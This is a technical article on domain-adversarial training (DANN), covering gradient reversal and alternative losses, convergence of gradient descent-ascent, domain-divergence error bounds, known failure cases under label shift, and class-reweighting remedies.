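The order of the two optimisations matters too. If the domain classifier is optimised last, the features must prevent every possible classifier from identifying the domain. If the features are optimised last, they only have to mislead one fixed classifier, and swapping the positions of the source and target features would do that while leaving the domains as far apart as before. The order makes no difference if the updates reach a saddle point. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) observes that simultaneous gradient steps do not clearly favour either order, and that GANs often behave as if the generator were optimised last.

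### Weak gradients where the domain is most obvious

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that early in training, when the generator's samples are poor, the discriminator classifies them as fake with near certainty and the generator gets almost no gradient. Gradient reversal has the same weakness, because the examples that the domain classifier labels correctly with the most confidence produce the weakest gradients. Training the features on swapped domain labels corrects this.

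Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, chose a third option, the domain-confusion loss. It compares the classifier's output with an even split over the $D$ domains:

$$L_{\mathrm{conf}} = -\sum_{d}\frac{1}{D}\log q_d,$$

where $q_d$ is the predicted probability of domain $d$. Tzeng and colleagues alternate between a step that lowers the classifier's ordinary loss and a step that lowers the confusion loss by changing the features.

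The table compares the three losses for a source example, with two domains and $\lambda = 1$. Each entry is the gradient at the domain classifier's output, just before the logistic function. A negative entry pushes the features towards the target domain, and a positive entry pushes them back towards the source.

| Predicted probability of "target" | Reversed gradient | Swapped labels | Confusion loss |
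|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.99 | −0.49 |
| 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.73 | −0.23 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.01 | +0.49 |

Gradient reversal gives the feature extractor the largest gradients on examples the domain classifier already gets wrong, while swapped labels give the largest gradients on examples it gets right. With both methods, the gradient from a source example is still nonzero when the classifier outputs one half, and opposite gradients from target examples are needed to cancel it. The confusion loss is the only one of the three whose gradient is zero at one half and changes direction past that point, moving the example back.

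Ganin and Lempitsky included such alternatives in a general construction in their Appendix A, where the domain classifier minimises one loss, $L_{d+}$, and the feature extractor minimises another, $L_{d-}$. The gradient reversal layer corresponds to the pair $(L_d, -\lambda L_d)$, and swapping the labels gives a different pair. (The appendix omits the minus sign from the cross-entropy formula.) The swap brought them no significant improvement, perhaps partly because their schedule started $\lambda$ at zero, which gave the domain gradient little weight when the swap should have helped most. Later methods, including ADDA, still adopted the swap.

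In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) tried to make a large language model forget selected knowledge by removing from its internal features whatever distinguishes the material to forget from the material to keep. Gradient reversal worked less well for them than alternating phases of training the classifier and training the model against it.

They attribute this to the sizes of the gradients, which they think should "vary inversely" for the classifier and the main network. The main network has to make a large change to a feature vector that is typical of its class, but the classifier has almost nothing left to learn from it. A feature vector on the boundary needs little change, but the classifier still has a lot to learn from it. Gradient reversal passes the same gradient to both sides, apart from its sign and a constant factor. The confusion loss suits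 the main network better by this argument, since its gradient is large for obvious examples and zero at the boundary. However, the appendix gives no figures for the comparison, and training in phases also changes how well prepared the classifier is when the model trains against it. The gradient sizes are therefore a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

### Why simultaneous steps can miss a saddle point

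Ganin and Lempitsky wrote that stochastic gradient descent with the reversal layer "converges to a saddle point" of $E$. They gave no proof, and the statement is not always true.

The simplest counterexample is $f(x,y) = xy$, where one side chooses $x$ to minimise $f$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The only saddle point is $(0,0)$. With step size $\eta$, the simultaneous updates are

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta x.$$

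Starting from $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the first step leads to $(1, 0.1)$ and the second to $(0.99, 0.2)$. The new squared distance from the saddle point is

$$(x-\eta y)^2 + (y+\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

because the cross terms cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. After 100 steps of 0.1 the factor is $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$, so the point has gone around the saddle about one and a half times and is 64% further away. Smaller steps slow the spiral without turning it inwards. With steps of 0.01, covering the same ground takes 1,000 steps and adds 5% to the distance. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the point circles the saddle forever, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* shows by solving the differential equations.

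The same circle appears in a small domain-adversarial network. Take the worked example from before, with source input $1$, target input $-1$, feature weight $w$ and domain weight $u$, and leave out the label loss. Both examples then have the same domain loss, $\log(1+e^{uw})$. With $\lambda = 1$ and very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\dot w = \sigma(uw)\,u, \qquad \dot u = -\sigma(uw)\,w,$$

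where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The rate of change of $w^2+u^2$ is $2\sigma(uw)(wu - uw) = 0$, so the weights move on an exact circle around $(0,0)$.

When training starts from $w = 0.5$ and $u = -2$, the feature weight shrinks to 0, where the two domains have identical features. Because $u$ is still about $-2.06$ at that point, the feature weight continues past 0 and becomes negative. This swaps the source and target features, so the classifier is wrong about both examples until $u$ changes sign. The domain loss swings between 0.11 and 2.24, passing through $\log 2$, so a single reading near $\log 2$ does not show that training has settled.

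The alternative losses behave better in this network. With swapped labels, $\tfrac12(w^2+u^2)$ changes at the rate $uw\,(1-2\sigma(uw))$, which is negative unless $uw = 0$. The weights spiral inwards, but the inward drift weakens near the centre, and steps of ordinary size leave them in a small orbit. With the confusion loss, $w$ moves towards 0 for any nonzero $u$ and stays there. A network with two weights and no label loss is weak evidence about deep networks, but it shows that losses with the same solution can differ in whether training finds it.

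### How curvature limits the learning rate

The function $xy$ is an extreme case because it has no curvature in $x$ or $y$ alone. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, studies a function that adds some near the origin:

$$f(x,y) = \tfrac{\gamma}{2}x^2 + xy - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.253.$$

The extra terms pull each variable towards 0 while the $xy$ term rotates the point around the saddle. With steps of 0.1, the point spirals inwards, and 100 steps reduce its distance from the saddle by 87%. With steps above about 0.48, it spirals outwards again. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would add the same kind of pull to the small network above.

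For a general network, the pull and the rotation near a solution appear in the eigenvalues of a matrix, the Jacobian of the update direction. An eigenvalue $a + ib$ with $a < 0$ combines a pull of strength $|a|$ with a rotation of speed $|b|$. Plain gradient steps approach the solution only if

$$\eta < \frac{-2a}{a^2+b^2}$$

for every eigenvalue. In ordinary training, where all parameters lower one loss, the matrix is symmetric and there is no rotation. The reversal layer makes it asymmetric, and fast rotation can force the learning rate to be very small.

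*Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) derives nearly the same bound, with $b^2 - a^2$ in the denominator. Its example has eigenvalues of about $-3 \pm 99i$. The paper gives a maximum learning rate of 0.0062, but its own formula gives 0.0006. At 0.0062, the distance would grow by about 16% per step.

Acuna and colleagues treat the feature extractor, label predictor and domain classifier as three players, each with its own cost. They define a solution as a local Nash equilibrium, where no player can lower its cost by a small change to its own parameters. Since the costs of neural networks aren't convex, an equilibrium may not exist. The number of players can also change the answer. Take

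$$J = 2\omega_1\omega_2 + \tfrac12\omega_1^2 + \tfrac12\omega_2^2 - \tfrac12\omega_3^2,$$

where players 1 and 2 lower $J$ and player 3 raises it. At the origin, no player can improve alone. If players 1 and 2 act as one, they can move to $(-1, 1)$ and lower $J$ from 0 to $-1$. A three-player equilibrium is therefore not always a saddle point of $E$, where the feature extractor and label predictor form one side.

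### Replacing the optimiser

Acuna and colleagues view gradient descent as a crude way of following a smooth path, and propose a more accurate one. If $v(w)$ is the vector of all the updates' gradients, including the reversed one, the second-order Runge–Kutta method takes the step

$$w \leftarrow w - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\Big(v(w) + v\big(w - \eta\,v(w)\big)\Big).$$

It takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then takes the real step from the starting point using the average of the gradients at the two points. The older extragradient method also takes a trial step, but its real step uses only the gradients at the trial point.

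Another remedy, from *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025), needs no trial step and instead deliberately takes some steps in the wrong direction. A simple version works on $xy$. First $x$ takes a correct step while $y$ takes a wrong one, then they swap. The rotation cancels, and each pair of steps multiplies the distance to the solution by exactly $1-\eta^2$.

The table shows what each method does on $xy$ in 100 steps of 0.1.

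| Method | Gradient computations per step | Distance from the saddle point |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1 | 64% larger |
| Alternating steps | 1 | within about 5% of the start |
| Second-order Runge–Kutta | 2 | 0.1% larger |
| Extragradient | 2 | 39% smaller |
| Paired correct and wrong steps | 1 | 39% smaller |

The Runge–Kutta method follows the circle almost perfectly, so it won't reach the solution if the path never does. Acuna and colleagues' guarantee excludes this case by assuming that training starts near an equilibrium that pulls it in from every direction. They concede that this assumption may fail in practice and is hard to check. Their analysis also uses gradients computed on the full dataset instead of random batches.

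Their experiments rank the methods differently from the table. When they trained DANN on MNIST digits to recognise USPS digits, extragradient failed at learning rates above 0.006 and did worse than every other optimiser, including plain gradient descent. Runge–Kutta did best. Among the commonly used optimisers, plain gradient descent worked at the largest learning rates, while Adam was the least stable and diverged above 0.001.

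On VisDA-2017, where the source images are renderings of 3D models and the target images are real photographs, DANN reached 71.7% accuracy with a carefully tuned momentum optimiser and 73.8% with Runge–Kutta. For the Runge–Kutta run, Acuna and colleagues also raised the learning rate to 0.2 and used a batch size of 128, so the optimiser may not account for all of the gain. f-DAL, a later adversarial method, improved more, from 72.9% to 76.4%. Runge–Kutta also took 10,500 iterations instead of 29,500, but it computes the gradients twice per iteration, so the saving in computation is closer to 30% than to two thirds.

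These results support the view that the optimiser limits domain-adversarial training. They also show that a network can learn useful features without a guarantee of convergence, since the ordinary optimiser came within about two points of the better one on DANN.

### What researchers have proved since

Most convergence theorems still require strong assumptions. According to *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, plain descent-ascent has guarantees in only a few settings. One is strong convexity and concavity, where the objective curves upwards in one side's variables and downwards in the other's, each by at least a fixed amount. Another is ordinary convexity and concavity with bounded gradients, where the guarantee covers only the average of the points visited. Averaging works on $xy$ because the points circle the solution, and the average of a circle is its centre. For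 a deep network, averaging the weights from different stages of a cycle can give a useless model.

*On gradient descent-ascent flows in metric spaces* (2025) extends the first setting from lists of numbers to probability distributions. It proves exponentially fast convergence under strong convexity and concavity, and leaves weaker conditions to future work. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) allows the curvature to vanish at the saddle point. Its method updates an estimate of the gradients quickly and both sides' variables slowly. However, the two sides can interact only through a term like $xy$, and the rest of the objective must be convex in one side's variables and concave in the other's.

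Mourrat shows that one popular way of relaxing these assumptions fails. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires that

$$f(z) - \inf f \le C\,|\nabla f(z)|^2$$

for some constant $C$. The gradient can then be small only where the function is close to its minimum. This is enough for ordinary gradient descent to converge quickly, even on functions that are not convex. For a min-max problem, the natural extension is to require the condition on both sides.

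Mourrat constructed a smooth function on a square that meets this two-sided condition and whose gradient is zero only at a saddle point at the origin. Near the origin it equals the function with $\gamma \approx 0.253$ above, and small enough steps from there lead to the saddle. Further out, descent-ascent follows closed loops forever. Making the function strongly convex in one variable does not remove the loops. The proof covers infinitely small steps, although Mourrat expects the same result for finite ones. A domain-adversarial network's starting point could therefore determine whether it converges, even if each side's own problem is easy.

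Letting one side learn much faster than the other restores convergence under the two-sided condition. It does not help on $xy$, where it only stretches the circle into an ellipse. In domain-adversarial training, the domain classifier is the natural choice for the faster side, because it can then stay close to its optimum while the features change slowly. This would bring training closer to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but it could weaken the gradients if the domains are easy to separate.

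*FAST-CAD* (2025), which presents a system for diagnosing strokes, applies the two-speed argument directly to gradient reversal and states that training converges almost surely to the saddle point. Its proof is unreliable. The stated objective has the domain classifier maximise its own loss, but the next step of the proof assumes the opposite. The argument also needs the classifier to learn faster than the features so that it stays near its optimum, but the learning rates shrink as $t^{-1}$ for the classifier and $t^{-2/3}$ for the features, which makes the classifier slower. The paper also calls these rates constant, although they shrink over time.

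## Why should hiding the domain help, and when does it hurt?

When training goes well, the label predictor makes few mistakes on source examples, and even a strong domain classifier cannot tell source features from target features. This does not guarantee a low error on the target domain, because training never used target labels. The usual argument for expecting a low target error rests on a theorem that puts an upper limit on that error, from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010).

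### Measuring distance with a classifier

The theorem needs a measure of how far apart two domains are. Take a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers that output 0 or 1, such as all linear classifiers. The $\mathcal{H}$-divergence between source and target is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\Pr_S[h(x)=1]-\Pr_T[h(x)=1]\big|,$$

where "sup" means the largest value that any classifier in the class can reach. The divergence runs from 0 to 2. If a feature is on for 80% of source examples and 20% of target examples, the classifier that outputs 1 when the feature is on gives $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$.

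The divergence between two domains depends on the class of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only the two constant classifiers, the divergence is 0 for any pair of domains. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible classifier, the divergence reflects every difference between the distributions, but no finite sample is enough to estimate it reliably. Ben-David and colleagues therefore use classes of limited complexity, for which unlabelled samples from both domains are enough to estimate the divergence.

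In practice, one trains a classifier to predict the domain and converts its error into a distance. Suppose half the examples come from each domain and $h(x)=1$ means "target". The error is then

$$\epsilon = \tfrac12\big(\Pr_S[h=1] + 1 - \Pr_T[h=1]\big),$$

so the difference between the two probabilities is $1-2\epsilon$. Doubling it gives the proxy $\mathcal{A}$-distance:

$$\hat d_{\mathcal{A}} = 2(1-2\epsilon).$$

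A classifier that guesses at random has $\epsilon = 0.5$ and gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.1 gives 1.6, and a perfect classifier gives 2. The distance is called a "proxy" because the best classifier in a class is usually too hard to compute. A poorly trained classifier makes the domains look closer than they are.

### An upper limit on the target error

Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the error rates of a label predictor $h$ on the two domains. For two possible labels, and leaving out a correction for finite samples, the theorem states that

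$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \beta, \qquad \beta = \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

The last term, $\beta$, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach. The middle term is half the divergence between the domains, measured with classifiers that mark the inputs on which two members of $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. If the source error is 5%, the divergence is 0.2 and the best joint error is 4%, the target error is at most 5% + 10% + 4% = 19%.

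The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\beta$. On the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \Pr_T[h\neq h^*].$$

By the definition of the divergence, the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree is at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ higher on the target than on the source. They can disagree on a source example only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these bounds gives the theorem.

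The correction for finite samples is large. With $m$ unlabelled examples from each domain, a class of complexity $d$ (its VC dimension) and a probability $\delta$ that the bound fails, Ben-David and colleagues add

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For linear classifiers on 100 features, with 2,000 examples per domain and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 3.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. In practice, it is useful as a guide to what a learning algorithm should try to reduce.

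DANN tries to reduce the first two terms, using the label loss to lower the source error and the reversed gradient of the domain loss to lower the divergence. Ganin and colleagues present their method as a direct implementation of this trade-off, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. They add that the domain classifier should be able to represent any function that the label predictor can. The 2010 theorem requires somewhat more, because the domain classifier has to detect regions where two label predictors disagree. If the label predictors are linear, a domain classifier with two hidden layers can represent such a region, but the single logistic unit in the shallow version of DANN generally cannot.

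In a toy experiment by Ganin and colleagues, hiding the domain helps as intended. The source data form two interlocking crescents, one for each label, and the target data are the same crescents rotated by 35°. An ordinary network with 15 hidden neurons separates the source crescents but misclassifies part of the target. Most of its neurons also carry information about the rotation, which a domain classifier can use. DANN's hidden layer lacks the two most common patterns among those neurons, and DANN classifies both domains perfectly.

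### Amazon reviews, and an awkward case

Ganin and colleagues also measured the distance on real data, Amazon product reviews in four categories. They mixed source and target feature vectors, trained linear support vector machines on half of them to predict the domain, and took the lowest error on the other half as $\epsilon$. The distance between domains was smaller for DANN's features than for the raw word counts or the features of an ordinary network, also with 100 hidden units.

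DANN improved accuracy only slightly. Averaged over the twelve pairs of categories, it classified 76.3% of target reviews correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. A method that made the domains easier to tell apart improved accuracy far more.

That method is the denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore words deleted at random from a text. It needs no labels, so it can train on reviews from every category. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of why this helps. The phrase "energy efficient" doesn't appear in the book reviews used to train a classifier, so the classifier gives it no weight. In kitchen reviews the phrase tends to occur with words like "good" and "love", so the autoencoder learns to link them, and the classifier can then use the phrase.

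Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, found that such features cut the average error on the target category from 24.3% to 16.7%. They expected the $\mathcal{A}$-distance to fall as well, but it rose. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect with a faster version of the method. When Ganin and colleagues trained their ordinary network on features from this version, its average accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.3%, even though the distance between the domains had increased.

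Glorot and colleagues suggested that the autoencoder separates information about the product from information about the reviewer's opinion. To test this, they trained classifiers to recognise either the domain or the opinion using as few features as possible. The two kinds of classifier had far fewer features in common when they used the autoencoder's features than when they used raw words. Chen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a generally better description of a text helps with both tasks.

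Neither result contradicts the theorem, which only gives an upper limit on the target error. The divergence depends on all classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, including those that use features the label predictor ignores. Adding a feature that encodes the domain would raise the divergence to its maximum of 2, but a label predictor that gave this feature zero weight would be as accurate as before. Better features can also lower the source error and the best joint error by more than the divergence rises.

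Hiding the domain is therefore not necessary for good transfer. *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019) supports this with four more datasets. Its features increased the distance between domains on one dataset, decreased it on another and had mixed effects on the other two, but accuracy was good on all four.

Hiding the domain can still help. When Ganin and colleagues ran DANN on top of the autoencoder's features, the distance dropped sharply and the average accuracy rose by another percentage point, to 81.3%.

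### The term that training leaves out

DANN cannot reduce the best joint error $\beta$, because computing it requires target labels. This would not matter if the features were fixed, since $\beta$ would be constant. But DANN changes the features, and the label predictor can only use the information they retain.

The label loss keeps the extractor from giving every input the same features. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an example where adaptation fails despite this loss. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform on $(-1, 0)$ and have label 1 if they are above $-\tfrac12$. Target inputs are uniform on $(1, 2)$ and have label 1 if they are below $\tfrac32$. A simple rule that gives label 1 only to inputs between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ classifies both domains perfectly, so the best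 joint error is 0.

Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & x \le 0\\ x-1 & x > 0.\end{cases}$$

Both domains become uniform on $(0, 1)$, and no domain classifier can beat chance. But the source examples with label 1 are now in the upper half of the interval, and the target examples with label 1 are in the lower half. The source input $-0.25$ has label 1 and the target input $1.75$ has label 0, yet both have the feature $0.75$. Whatever label a predictor gives to that feature, it is wrong in exactly one domain. The same holds for every other feature value, so

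$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T = 1$$

for every possible label predictor. A predictor that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target example. The theorem still holds, but $\beta$ has risen from 0 to 1, so it no longer limits anything.

A feature extractor that replaced each target input $x$ with $2-x$ instead of $x-1$ would have solved the problem. The features would again be uniform on $(0, 1)$ in both domains, and the labels would also match. Both extractors allow a label loss of zero and reduce the domain classifier to chance, so DANN's objective has the same value for both. The network's architecture and initial weights determine which one training finds.

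### Different label frequencies

In that example, half the examples in each domain have label 1, and the failure comes from an unlucky choice of features. If label 1 is more common in one domain than in the other, no choice of domain-invariant features can avoid errors.

Suppose half the source examples and 90% of the target examples have label 1. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the label predictor outputs 1 equally often in both. A predictor that is perfect on the source outputs 1 half the time, so it is wrong on at least 40% of target examples. More generally, if the predictor outputs 1 at any rate $p$, its source error is at least $|p-0.5|$ and its target error is at least $|p-0.9|$, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4.

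Zhao and colleagues proved a more general lower bound that also covers features that are only partly aligned:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}(\text{labels})}-\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}(\text{features})}\Big)^2 .$$

Each JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between source and target, measured here in bits, so its maximum is 1. The bound applies when the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the features do. It holds because predictions are computed from the features and so cannot differ more between the domains than the features do. If the true labels differ more than the features, some predictions must be wrong.

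For the 50/50 and 90/10 split with perfectly aligned features, the label divergence is 0.147 bits and the lower bound on the joint error is about 0.07. This is correct but much weaker than the 0.4 from counting predictions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. In their counterexample, the bound is 0 and the joint error is 1.

The counting argument also applies to partial alignment. A label predictor that is perfect on both domains outputs 1 for 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples. A domain classifier that predicts "target" whenever the predicted label is 1 would then be right 70% of the time. An accurate network's features must therefore contain some information about the domain, and pushing the domain classifier's accuracy down to 50% forces the network to make mistakes. Using separate feature extractors for the two domains does not help, because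 the argument depends only on the features they produce.

### Target accuracy that peaks and then falls

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN with a gradient reversal layer on three sets of digit images, MNIST, USPS and photographed house numbers (SVHN), which contain the digits in different proportions. In all four source–target pairs that they plotted, accuracy on the target rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving.

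The decline fits the theory, since longer training aligns the features more closely. On its own, though, it is weak evidence that label frequencies caused the decline. Training could also have matched the features of different digits to each other, as in the counterexample, or the min-max training could have drifted.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, ran a more controlled test. They used MNIST as the source and a second copy as the target, then removed digit classes from the target one at a time. The remaining target images were of the same kind as the source images, so a source-only model should have worked well. DANN got steadily worse as they removed more classes. With the digits 0, 1 and 2 missing, about 30% of the source has no counterpart in the target. If the features align perfectly and the source error is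 zero, the classifier must label about 30% of the target images 0, 1 or 2, all wrongly.

They repeated the test with MNIST-M, the digits on photographic backgrounds, as the target. DANN helped when the label frequencies were similar, but with enough classes missing it did no better than a source-only model.

Johansson and colleagues then froze DANN's features and trained a new label predictor on them using the true target labels. This predictor was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on labelled target data, so the features still contained the information needed to recognise the digits. But DANN had mapped the target digits to parts of the feature space where the source-trained predictor gave the wrong answer.

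### Lost information and domains that do not overlap

In other cases, the feature extractor discards the information that determines the label. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two input variables, each between $-1$ and $1$. In both domains, the label is 1 whenever the second variable is positive. The two variables always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target.

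Suppose the feature extractor can keep only one of the two variables. Each is uniform on $(-1, 1)$ in both domains, so either choice gives perfectly domain-invariant features. Either choice also allows zero source error, because in the source the second variable is positive exactly when the first is negative. But the target error is 0 if the extractor keeps the second variable, while if it keeps the first, the rule that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong.

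In this problem, the relation between inputs and labels is the same everywhere, and a perfect domain-invariant feature exists. However, the domains do not overlap, since no target example resembles any source example in both variables at once. The labelled data therefore cannot show which variable matters, and no other algorithm could determine it from these data either.

Johansson and colleagues argue that domain invariance is stricter than necessary when the domains overlap. If the source contains examples of everything in the target, a classifier can learn the right answers from the source alone, even if the proportions differ. They compared a pair of distributions in which the source covered the whole target with a pair in which part of the target lay outside the source. A common kernel measure of distance was smaller for the second pair, even though adaptation is harder there.

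They proposed a different upper bound on the target risk, with three parts:

- the source loss, reweighted wherever source features are common enough to make this reliable
- a penalty for target features that fall where source features are rare
- the additional target error caused by information that the feature extractor has discarded.

In the experiment with missing digits, the penalty would be at or near zero, because the source covers everything in the target. The third part depends on target labels, so it can't be measured during training. It is zero if the extractor is invertible, meaning that the input can be reconstructed from the features. But an invertible extractor keeps all the information about the domain. Johansson and colleagues suggest adding a loss for poor reconstruction as a compromise, so that the features discard less information.

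### Is covariate shift enough?

One defence of domain-adversarial training is to assume covariate shift, under which $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both domains. Zhao and colleagues proved another upper bound, in which the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules takes the place of $\beta$:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_{\tilde{\mathcal{H}}}(S,T) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\;\mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}.$$

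Here $f_S$ and $f_T$ give the probability of label 1 in each domain, and $\tilde{\mathcal{H}}$ is a class built from disagreements between classifiers, much like $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$. Under covariate shift the last term is zero, so a small source error and a small divergence guarantee a small target error.

For DANN, however, the covariate shift assumption has to hold for the features, and covariate shift in the inputs does not guarantee this. In the counterexample with uniform inputs, one rule labels all inputs correctly, but after the transformation the feature value $0.75$ corresponds to label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. The example with two variables fails in the same way. The assumption carries over from the inputs to the features if the features keep everything relevant to the label in both domains, but checking this also requires target labels.

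The counterexamples prove that DANN can fail but give little evidence of how often it does. DANN does well on MNIST-M even though the domains do not overlap, which Johansson and colleagues take as evidence that suitable domain-invariant features exist for that problem. MNIST-M is also a favourable case because its digits come from MNIST, so the two domains have similar label frequencies.

### Reweighting the source classes

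A more practical reply deals with label frequencies directly. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, replace the goal of identical feature distributions with a weaker one. Within each class, the features should have the same distribution in both domains:

$$p_S(z \mid y) = p_T(z \mid y) \quad \text{for every label } y,$$

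where $z$ is the feature vector. They call this generalised label shift. It allows the classes to differ in frequency, so it does not conflict with perfect accuracy. If it holds, the sum of the two domains' errors is at most twice the source error rate on the worst class.

The condition refers to target labels, but a weaker consequence of it does not. Give each source example the weight

$$w_y = \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)},$$

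and the weighted source features should have the same distribution as the target features. In the example with 50/50 and 90/10 splits, source examples with label 1 get a weight of 1.8 and the others get 0.2. DANN needs only a small change, which is to multiply each source example's domain loss by its weight.

The remaining problem is to find the weights without knowing how common each label is in the target. Tachet des Combes and colleagues infer them from the network's predictions. Suppose the label predictor is right about 90% of the examples of each class in the source. If generalised label shift holds, it is also right about 90% of each class in the target, so there it outputs label 1 for $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1 = 82\%$ of examples. The weights must then satisfy

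$$0.45\,w_1+0.05\,w_0=0.82, \qquad 0.05\,w_1+0.45\,w_0=0.18.$$

The coefficients are the shares of source examples with each combination of predicted and true label. The solution is $w_1=1.8$ and $w_0=0.2$, which are the correct weights. With real data the shares are noisy, so the method finds the non-negative weights that fit best. It updates them after each pass through the data by averaging the new estimate with the old one.

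Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 tasks from MNIST and USPS by dropping random classes from one of the domains. The reweighted version beat DANN on all 100, by 6.55 percentage points on average, and the gain grew with the difference in label frequencies. Giving the method the true weights raised the average gain to 8.14 points.

They also tested full datasets, both as they are and with a source made unbalanced by removing 70% of the examples from half of the source classes. The table shows the average accuracy on the target in percent. Office-Home is a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles.

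| Data | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted, estimated weights | Reweighted, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| MNIST and USPS, unbalanced source | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| VisDA, unbalanced source | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-Home, unbalanced source | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

Unbalancing the source classes removed most of DANN's advantage on VisDA and left it only half a point better than no adaptation on Office-Home. Reweighting recovered much of the lost advantage, but it made little difference on the original datasets, whose classes are fairly balanced.

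These results are stronger evidence about label frequencies than the declining curves of Zhao and colleagues, because one experiment isolates the cause. The full method also reweights the label loss, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested each change separately on the unbalanced digits, using the true weights. Reweighting only the label loss raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, while reweighting only the domain loss raised it to 94.4%, almost the full method's whole gain. On the same digits, DANN's accuracy fell after a few passes through the training data, while the reweighted version kept improving.

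All these accuracies come from the best point in training, chosen using the target test labels, which nobody could do in a real application. This inflates every method's accuracy, and probably DANN's most of all, since its accuracy falls later in training.

Reweighting requires the source to contain every class that occurs in the target, and the estimated weights are not guaranteed to approach the true ones. If each class is equally common in both domains, all the true weights are 1 and the method is the same as DANN. Reweighting therefore does not prevent the failure in the first counterexample of Zhao and colleagues, where the label frequencies already match. Methods that align the features class by class are meant to address that failure.

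### Newer theory

Recent work mostly extends these results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, still starts its discussion of domain adaptation from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. It adds that making two input distributions look similar cannot create label information that the source lacks.

Some of the new bounds account for the features being learned. The 2010 theorem treats them as fixed, so its correction for finite samples does not cover a search through millions of possible feature extractors. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) includes the feature extractor's complexity in its bound. The paper combines adversarial training with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to different versions of the same example. For networks of fixed size,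 the statistical part of the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples, so four times as much unlabelled data would halve it. The result does not require the chosen networks to be able to represent the ideal functions exactly.

*On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) instead bounds the error using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The bound covers arbitrary learned features by adding a penalty for imperfect feature extraction. But the proof assumes the lemma that supplies this penalty, so the step that matters most for DANN is not fully proved.

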